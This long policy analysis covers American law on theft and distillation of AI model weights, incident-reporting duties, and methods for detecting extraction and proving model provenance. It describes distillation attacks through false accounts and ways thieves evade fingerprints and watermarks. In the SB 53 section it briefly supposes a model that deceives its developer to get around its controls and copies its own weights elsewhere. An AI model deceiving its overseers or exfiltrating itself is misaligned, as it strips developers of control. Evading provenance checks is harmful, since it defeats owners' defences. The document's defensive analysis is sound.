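The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act provides for sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must have happened in January 2023 or later and pose a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. For a company, the president must impose at least five sanctions from a list that includes freezing its property and restricting exports to it. The State Department used this law against Ding's company and MiraclePlus in October 2026.

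Officials do not need a conviction first, but they do need a stolen trade secret, so the doubts about distillation apply here too. Sokhansanj warns that if the government defined distillation as trade-secret theft to punish Chinese companies, the definition could spread to private lawsuits between American companies. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes sanctioning Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation itself. That seems better because false accounts are easier to define than improper learning.

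The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A committee from several departments can add a company, even if no trade secret is involved, when it has specific grounds to believe the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests.

By June 2026 such a panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the case against DeepSeek rested on its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation,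 according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

On 23 November, Commerce blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, as well as the cloud company Megaspeed and five related firms. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* links the blacklisting to an investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Because the investigation concerns chips, the blacklisting is no precedent for punishing distillation, although Anthropic attributes the largest known distillation campaign to Alibaba.

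A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips, but does not stop it from opening accounts under false names.

The US International Trade Commission can ban imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place abroad. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), however, a federal appeals court limited this power to physical goods. The commission could keep out chips built from stolen designs, but probably not a model that Americans download or query online.

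### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would avoid the trade-secret question by defining a "model extraction attack". Legisletter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* summarises such an attack as querying a closed model to copy it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. The bill's text, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, calls training legitimate research if it follows the owner's terms.

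The bill would give officials 180 days to identify the attackers and the suppliers of false accounts. According to Just Security, it would also create a public list of attackers and require a vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could choose whether to freeze their property, which would leave room for bargaining with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

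Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a related bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), on 5 August. It is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. Tiwari reported in November that both bills were still in committee. She objects that neither covers an American company that distils another's model, and proposes a narrow law against large-scale extraction by anyone. Sokhansanj opposes new rights over model outputs because he thinks they would concentrate power in the few companies that already lead.

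The AI Cyber Defense Act, a more modest House proposal from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers.

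The annual defence bill was the quickest way for any of this to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists parts of the BLADE Act among the texts that lawmakers were circulating for that bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three other bills, all about chips and chipmaking equipment. She does not mention the BLADE Act, so its place in the package was uncertain. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

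## Do developers have to report a theft?

An American developer whose weights are stolen generally does not have to tell the government unless someone dies or is injured as a result, or the developer has listed shares and the loss matters to investors. European rules require more. A unit that analyses reports therefore depends largely on what companies choose to tell it.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

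In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the company lost algorithmic secrets rather than weights. Executives told the staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach in July 2024, from a New York Times report that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The report relied on two anonymous people who knew of the incident, but OpenAI did not dispute it. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), a spokesperson said the company had told its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

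The executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That fits American law. The states require companies to notify people whose personal data leaks, but not to announce the loss of company secrets.

They also did not tell the FBI. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting alone and not for a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. This reason is weaker, because a private hacker can sell what they take, and a victim working alone has little chance of finding out who the buyer is. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's tools or network addresses from other cases if it had received a report.

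After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

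In October 2024 OpenAI chose to publicise a different attack. Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI's staff. The company's security controls blocked the emails before they reached work inboxes. A company loses little by announcing an attack it blocked, so its public disclosures may make its defences look better than they are.

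### What the law requires

No federal law specifically requires a developer to report stolen weights. The 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them, but not to report thefts. Trump has since revoked the order. Five other sets of rules could apply to some thefts.

| Rule | Does theft of weights alone trigger it? | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality |
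|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No: the theft must result in death or bodily injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to the federal government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No: the theft must result in death or bodily injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | State agencies may withhold trade secrets from public-records requests |
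| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Not clearly under the Act, which lists harms; yes under the code, for a serious breach | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the Act; five days under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on cyber incidents | Only if the theft is material to investors | The public, through a stock-market filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | None, though the attorney general can delay publication |
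| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Probably, under the rule proposed in 2024 | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. If a foreign agency copied a developer's best model and used it for a year without hurting anyone, this law would not require the developer to tell California, even if it expected the thief to misuse the model.

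Harm from a catastrophe also counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. For example, a stolen model might carry out a cyberattack without human supervision and cause more than $1 billion of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that tricked its staff and copied its own weights elsewhere, but not a person who stole the same weights.

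A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. The same maximum applies if it breaks its published safety framework or makes misleading claims about following it. So a developer that promises in its framework to tell the authorities about stolen weights has to do so.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not their company reports it. This protection might cover an employee who knew that thieves had a model capable of helping to build biological weapons, but probably not one who knew only of a stolen training method.

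California will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low total would not be evidence that few developers had lost model weights.

Under New York's RAISE Act, developers must report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed went further and required a report if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which brought key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

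New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the 72 hours can begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But when the incident is a theft, the 72 hours start only after someone has been hurt, so the shorter deadline gives officials little early warning.

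#### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice was published in July 2025 to help companies comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the removal of model weights, even if the breach has caused none of these harms.

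OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which refused to sign, could more easily argue that a theft without visible harm is not a serious incident. An American developer that signed may have to report a theft to EU officials even if US law doesn't require it to tell the US government.

#### Rules for listed companies and critical infrastructure

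An incident is material under the SEC's rule if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A theft of weights could easily be material for a company that earns most of its revenue from one family of models. A company as large as Google might decide that the theft of a single model was not material. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in September 2026, so the rule did not apply to them.

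The rule does give listed companies a reason to tell the FBI about a theft, because a company that wants to delay publication, for example to trace the thief first, has to send its request to the FBI. The attorney general can grant the delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

CIRCIA could apply more widely than any other American rule. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most of the larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would require them to report a "substantial loss of confidentiality". That description fits stolen weights and perhaps stolen methods. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026.

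If the 2023 breach at OpenAI happened again, neither state law would require a report, because the hacker took no weights and injured nobody. The SEC's rule would not apply to a private company. CIRCIA might apply once its rule is in force, and the European code might apply if the breach was serious enough. None of these five rules clearly covers distillation.

### Where a company can report voluntarily

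A developer can report a theft by calling an FBI field office or filling in the online form of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024, many about phishing, extortion and investment fraud, so an online report may wait a long time to be read. A developer whose weights are being copied would do better to phone an agent.

The IPR Center also takes reports of IP theft through a form on its website. Its IP Protect service helps small businesses guard against theft, fraud and cyberattacks, and might suit a start-up whose engineer left with confidential documents. Larger developers are more likely to have contacts at the FBI already.

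Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break in and dangerous new abilities. Sharing warnings this way can be faster than going through an agency, and it reaches the companies most likely to be attacked next. But xAI did not sign the agreement, which does not oblige anyone to inform the government. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, was a witness at a June congressional hearing on AI security, according to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

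### Why companies stay silent

A company that admits its model weights were stolen tells investors that someone else may now have its main product. Confidential reporting reduces the risk that investors find out, and both SB 53 and CIRCIA exempt reports from public-records requests. But agencies can leak reports or be hacked, and a report that explains how a thief got in would help other thieves. SB 53 only partly addresses this, by requiring California officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before they share a report.

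Companies also worry that customers or shareholders could use a report as evidence of poor security in a lawsuit. CIRCIA bars them from using a required report as evidence in court and prevents regulators from punishing a company on the basis of the report alone. It does not protect the underlying records, so a shareholder's lawyer could still demand the server logs that the company used to write the report.

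A company may also fear that a prosecution would expose its secrets. In federal trade-secret cases, judges must take steps to keep secrets confidential, and owners can explain under seal why a document should stay private. Information shared with prosecutors keeps its trade-secret protection unless the owner agrees to give that up. These protections are fairly strong, but prosecutors must still show the defence enough to prove that a secret existed. In the Ding case, prosecutors publicly described Google's technology only in general terms.

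Developers may worry that sharing information about thefts with competitors would break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. The Act lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, and Congress then renewed it for short periods, first to January 2026 and then to September 2026. A company's lawyers therefore have to check whether it is still in force. They would also have to decide whether details of a distiller's false accounts count as cyber-threat information, which is less clear than it is for details of a break-in.

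No law protects a company from awkward political questions. In April 2026, two senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals each employed and how many of those had access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Employers cannot simply exclude people because of their nationality, as The Star noted in OpenAI's case. A company that reported a theft by a foreign employee could expect many more such questions.

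Companies rarely explain why they didn't report a theft, so it is hard to know how much each concern matters. OpenAI's executives reportedly considered the 2023 breach minor, and did not cite lawsuits or antitrust law as reasons for staying silent. No rule required them to consult anyone else. A clear duty to report might therefore increase reporting more than better legal protection would.

### What Congress has had to ask

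The two senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, also asked the nine companies whether they had policies to notify the US government when they detected security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The senators would have had little reason to ask if federal law already required the companies to report such threats.

On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent similar letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in translation, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked how they guard against such theft. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing an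 advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger humanity. None of the five companies had commented when Reuters published its report.

Khanna had already questioned witnesses in April at a hearing on China's efforts to acquire American AI, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). He still had to ask the companies, which suggests that Congress receives no regular count of attempted thefts. Others in government may have one. The FBI or the intelligence agencies may know of cases they have not shared with him, or that he cannot discuss in public. He may also have asked because he wanted the companies to commit themselves in writing.

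In November the committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after seven months of classified briefings and consultations with frontier developers. One group of the report's recommendations concerns sharing information about threats. Its five main findings are about Chinese open-weight models and the use of American models to train them. None is about stolen weights, although the report's classified annex may cover them.

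Khanna cannot compel the companies to answer, because a committee's senior minority member cannot issue a subpoena alone. Even a complete answer would include only the attempts the companies had noticed.

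## How can a theft be detected and proved?

To detect and prove a theft, a developer has to notice that something is leaving its systems, show that another model derives from its own, and establish who was responsible. Evidence for one of these may be useless for the others. For example, a server log can record that someone copied a file but not where the copy went, and a test can show that two models are related without showing how one company obtained the other's weights.

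### Noticing that weights are leaving

Very few people need to open the complete set of weights. Engineers who build products with a model only have to send it questions. A developer can therefore log every account that reads the weight files and ask about any that is new, reads them at an unusual hour or reads far more than its owner's job requires.

The amount of data leaving the machines that hold the weights is probably the best signal, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. Suppose one server writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes per token. That comes to 3.5 gigabytes a day, so a 1.05-terabyte model is as large as 300 days of the server's answers. A thief who spread the copying over 100 days would still send 10.5 gigabytes a day, quadrupling the server's outgoing traffic. That amount would be hard to notice in the company's total traffic,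 because staff back up data and share videos. A thief would therefore try to move the weights to a machine that regularly sends large files before taking them out of the company.

Such comparisons require a record of normal activity. American and British cyber agencies advise organisations to establish a baseline of ordinary network activity, particularly for remote access, and to store their logs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). How long they store them also matters. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost the records of Ding's first seven months of uploads before it looked for them.

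Insiders are harder to spot because they have permission to open the files. An engineer may have an innocent reason to read another team's documents, upload files to a personal account or take a second job. Google, for example, found Ding's earlier uploads only after it heard about his speech in Beijing.

A developer can also plant decoys, often called canaries, such as a folder named "final weights backup" that no employee has any reason to open, or a fake password that appears to unlock the weight store. Anyone who opens the folder or tries the password sets off an alarm. These alarms are usually more reliable than those based on traffic, but the developer has to exclude backup and search software, which may open the folder automatically. A thief who knows where the real weights are, as an insider may, will avoid the decoys.

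### Noticing distillation

A distiller takes only answers that the developer already sends to customers, so the developer has to look at how customers behave. The NSA, CISA and FBI listed warning signs in their September 2026 advisory. Besides the signs in Help Net Security's summary, CyberInsider mentions accounts shared across several network addresses, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions similar payment details and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Most of the signs also have innocent explanations.

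| Warning sign | Why a distiller might cause it | Who else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use, with no human pauses | A program sends the questions | A firm that runs automated tests overnight |
| A new account that reaches its limit at once | The distiller expects the provider to close the account soon | A customer moving a finished product from another provider |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | The distiller spreads requests to stay under each account's limit | A company whose staff all use the same tool |
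| Company-sized traffic from a personal subscription | A subscription costs less than paying for each request | A very heavy user, or a small firm saving money |
| One account used from many network addresses | Several people or proxies share it | Someone who travels or uses a privacy service |
| Huge numbers of queries on one topic | The distiller wants training data for one skill | A researcher testing the model on that skill |

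A single account can look ordinary. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that average would be about seven exchanges a day, fewer than many office workers have. Some accounts were surely much busier.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic has also built classifiers, which sort requests automatically, to find prompts designed to draw out a model's reasoning.

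The content of a request is rarely enough to show whether it is part of a theft. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, people also use each of the common distillation methods for benign purposes, which makes detection technically difficult. For example, a software firm might ask a strong model to grade a weaker one's answers to help it decide which to buy.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

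Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The number of fraudulent accounts matches Anthropic's, and the other figures are assumed.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
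| Flagged | 23,760 | 99,760 | 123,520 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 9,876,240 | 9,876,480 |
| All accounts | 24,000 | 9,976,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 19% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent, even though the detector has a low error rate, because there are more than 400 legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few distillers. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate accounts instead of 1%, about 70% of flagged accounts would be fraudulent. If a second check had the original error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 96% of the accounts that failed both would be fraudulent. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a legitimate firm that tests software all night would fail both a check for constant use and a check for high volume. Payment records or a phone call to the customer would be a better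 second check because they provide a different kind of information.

A provider's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The provider could reasonably ask all 123,520 flagged customers to confirm who they are, but closing their accounts would shut out nearly 100,000 legitimate customers.

### Giving suspected distillers altered answers

The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. According to Help Net Security, a provider can limit the depth of the reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different route, vary the style or secretly switch the customer to a weaker model. SecureWorld explains that the switch is kept secret because distillers who knew about it could find another way to gain access.

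The same secrecy also harms anyone wrongly suspected. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. In the assumed example, a provider that altered the answers to every flagged account would do this to four innocent customers for each distiller. One of them might be a hospital supplier that uses the model overnight to check documents. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider must first recognise which accounts are theirs.

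Distillers may also be better than ordinary customers at noticing the change. CyberInsider reports that the Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect degraded answers. Few other customers have a reason to run such checks, so the measure could be more likely to fool innocent customers than distillers.

Some ways of altering answers are much less risky than others. Shortening the explanation of a correct answer does little harm to a customer who only needed the answer, but a weaker model will sometimes give that customer a wrong one. A provider could shorten explanations on moderate suspicion and use a weaker model only in confirmed cases. The agencies' summary is less strict and recommends altered answers for "suspected" attempts.

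Help Net Security also describes differential privacy, a technique that adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs. The noise makes it harder to extract information from the model, but more noise makes the answers less accurate. Providers would normally add it for everyone, so all customers would get less accurate answers. Providers can combine the technique with limits on how many requests each account may send.

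### Showing that one model derives from another

Suppose a developer finds a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like its own. Model provenance testing can help establish whether the rival copied it.

If the rival has published its weights and they are identical to the developer's, this proves that the model was copied, since two separate training runs would not produce the same trillion numbers by chance. A thief will usually have trained the model further, but this normally changes each weight only a little, so the weights still resemble the original ones. The weights of an independently trained model would not, because its training starts from different random numbers.

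Researchers have found several ways to measure the traces of an original model that remain in models derived from it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods based on stable patterns in a model's weights or internal activity. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, chosen to create a contradiction. The tester records how the change shifts the model's attention, meaning how strongly it connects each word with the others. Attention shifted in similar ways in models derived from Meta's Llama 2, but differently in a Qwen model.

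These methods require access to the suspect model's internals. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but a tester needs the owner's cooperation or a court order to examine a closed one. If a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen model in private, nobody outside the service can test it.

#### Fingerprints planted in advance

A developer can prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint. For example, it could train its model to answer a meaningless question with a particular random 12-digit number. An unrelated model would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing the number, so a correct answer from a rival's chatbot would be very strong evidence.

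The developer must plant the fingerprint before the theft, and the thief may remove it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) says that existing fingerprints often do not survive long further training or deliberate changes to the model. The thief could also filter out strange questions before they reach the model.

#### Comparing answers

Testers can work without a planted fingerprint by comparing how two models respond to the same prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models thousands of short random prompts and counted how often a suspect model chose the same next word as its possible parent. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measured the suspect's agreement with control models that were not its parents. They concluded that the suspect derived from the possible parent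 only if it agreed with that model significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent on 60% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. Random variation in that 15-point gap would typically be about 1.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but a shared source of training data could be. When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts, they found more of the true derivatives but also made more false accusations, because the test began to detect weaker similarities that had other causes.

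The choice of controls matters a great deal. A coding model, for example, will seem suspiciously close to another coding model if all the controls are general chatbots. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the accusations were correct on the more varied of the two collections of models. The results were best, with nearly all the accusations correct, when the researchers already had a particular parent in mind, as a developer looking for copies of its own model would.

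The base-rate problem also applies here. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. If a developer tested hundreds of rivals' models and only one or two were copies, a larger share of its accusations would be false.

#### Testing for the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that is harder to explain away. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model's training examples come in a random order, which is a bit like a very long serial number. Models retain examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. A copy keeps this pattern, even after further training on other material.

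To run the test, the original developer takes examples from its training data and measures how likely the suspect model is to produce each one. The developer then calculates the correlation, r, between that likelihood and the example's position in the training order. An independently trained model is unaffected by that order, so r should be close to zero.

The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a tiny correlation is convincing when there are enough examples. With n examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n. For a million examples that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times what we would expect by chance.

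This test needs no control models, and shared training data cannot cause a false match because only the order of the data matters. The test can also reveal mistakes in a model's documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

| | Comparing answers | Testing for training order |
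|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Text answers from the suspect, the possible parent and several controls | The original training data in order, and the suspect's word probabilities or enough answers to estimate them |
| Models tested | Over 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights | Over 40 derivatives of the public Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights |
| Results | 90–95% of accusations were correct; the test found 80–90% of true derivatives | In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a match with an independent model was roughly one in 100 million or less |
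| What can defeat it | Heavy retraining, deliberately changed answers or badly chosen controls | Retraining so severe that it damages the model, or limits on the number of queries |

The three derivatives that most clearly escaped the training-order test had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. A thief who evades the test in this way may be left with a model of little value.

Both studies used small models. A model with 12 billion weights is about a hundredth the size of a large frontier model. Most of the models tested also came from makers who were not trying to hide anything. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model, but its designers also assume that nobody detects the test questions or alters the answers. A company that had knowingly used stolen weights would have good reason to do both.

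A developer may also not want to reveal its training data to a court or a rival. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an independent expert can repeat the test.

#### Watermarks that survive distillation

A distilled model has its own weights and was not trained on the teacher's training data, so these tests may find nothing. A watermark in the teacher's answers is more promising.

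Yoon and colleagues describe a watermarking scheme in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green words. Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary, and the key is used to make new lists for every word. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. About 50% of the words in ordinary text would be green, compared with perhaps 60% in watermarked text.

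A student model that trains on watermarked answers may pick up a weak version of the same preference. Suppose 52% of the words it writes are green. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, the share of green words typically varies by about 1.6 points by chance, so 52% would not be suspicious. In 100,000 words it typically varies by only 0.16 points, so 52% would be overwhelming evidence. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reported that the trace could be detected when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, if the tester had access to the student's weights.

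A distiller can remove much of the watermark by having another model reword the answers before training on them. This takes extra computing power and may lose some of the detail in the reasoning.

A surviving watermark shows that the student trained on the teacher's answers, but not how it got them. Customers post answers from popular models online, and any developer that collects web pages will pick up some of them. To prove unauthorised distillation, the teacher's owner would also need evidence of the false accounts. It could watermark the answers it gives to suspected accounts with a separate key. Finding that watermark in a rival's model would connect the accounts to the training data, unless the rival had bought the transcripts from someone else.

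### Did Huawei's Pangu derive from Alibaba's Qwen?

In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both models are open-weight, so anyone could repeat the calculation behind the accusation, and the dispute was over how to interpret the result.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing four tables of weights that control attention. For each of the four, the accusers plotted the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, from the first layer to the last. They then compared the shapes of the curves using correlation, where a value of 1 would mean that two curves had exactly the same shape.

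Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927 across the four tables, while most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The accusers concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had converted Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. Huawei had reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens.

Huawei denied the accusation within days. Its research laboratory said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

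The accusers had some good evidence. They checked their method on models with a known history, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an older Qwen model, and the curves stayed similar. The feed-forward sections, another part of each layer, also matched closely between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

These checks show that the method recognises related models, but they give little evidence of how often it matches unrelated ones. The main comparison covered 66 pairs drawn from 12 models. Even if none of the other 65 pairs had matched as closely as the suspected pair, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 5%, and because the pairs share models, they don't count as 65 separate tests. The accusers attributed correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family to natural variation rather than copying. Curves that change gradually from layer to layer can also look alike for other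 reasons, such as similar design choices.

Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen. The accusers guessed that Huawei had replaced that part of the model. This is possible, but they added this explanation to fit their theory.

The evidence justified questioning Huawei but did not prove the accusation. Huawei could have answered the accusation by letting an independent expert examine saved copies of Pangu from early in training, before training on 13 trillion tokens could have hidden the model's origin. Alibaba could have tested Pangu for traces of the order of Qwen's training data, though the test might have failed. In their longest experiment, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the original order after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but the signal was much weaker.

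Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows others to modify it. Even with proof of copying, the complaint would have been that Huawei hid its use of the model and misdescribed its own work, not that it had stolen secret weights.

American courts would probably examine a test like this closely. When deciding whether a jury may hear scientific evidence, a judge considers, among other things, whether other experts have reviewed the method and whether it has a known error rate. The training-order test has a clear advantage on the second point because it gives an exact probability of a false match.

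### Who was responsible?

A provenance test can connect a company's model to stolen weights, but the company may have bought the weights from a criminal or downloaded them after someone else leaked them. Identifying the thief therefore requires evidence about people, accounts and payments.

A developer can see much of the evidence of a theft on its own systems. Anthropic attributed the three campaigns it announced in February with "high confidence". For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans, and it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

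However, a company sees only the last computer that connected to it. That computer may belong to an innocent person, in which case tracing an attack to it reveals almost nothing about the attacker. Executive Gov's *FBI Issues Warning, Seizes Tools Owned by QTFY Hacking Group* describes a China-linked group that broke into internet-connected household and office devices and combined them with commercial proxies and rented servers. The group's customers could route attacks through this network so that they appeared to come from outside China, and sometimes from inside the victim's own network.

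Identifying the hackers would not necessarily reveal who hired them. According to court documents, QTFY sold its services to clients that reportedly included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The same tools could therefore be used in a theft for a spy agency and in another for a private buyer.

Government agencies can do things that would mostly be illegal for a company. The FBI and the Justice Department obtained court orders to seize the internet domains that QTFY's tools needed to work. Investigators can demand records from banks and hosting companies, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit someone who knows who ordered the theft. According to ASIS International, the White House promised in its April 2026 memo to share information about foreign distillation attempts with American developers. That information could help developers connect accounts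 to a company they had not suspected.

#### How sure is sure enough?

On the scale that American intelligence analysts usually use, "likely" means a probability of about 55 to 80%. "High confidence" means that the evidence is good, not that the conclusion is certain. If the drafters of the September advisory followed that scale, they thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but saw a substantial chance that it did not.

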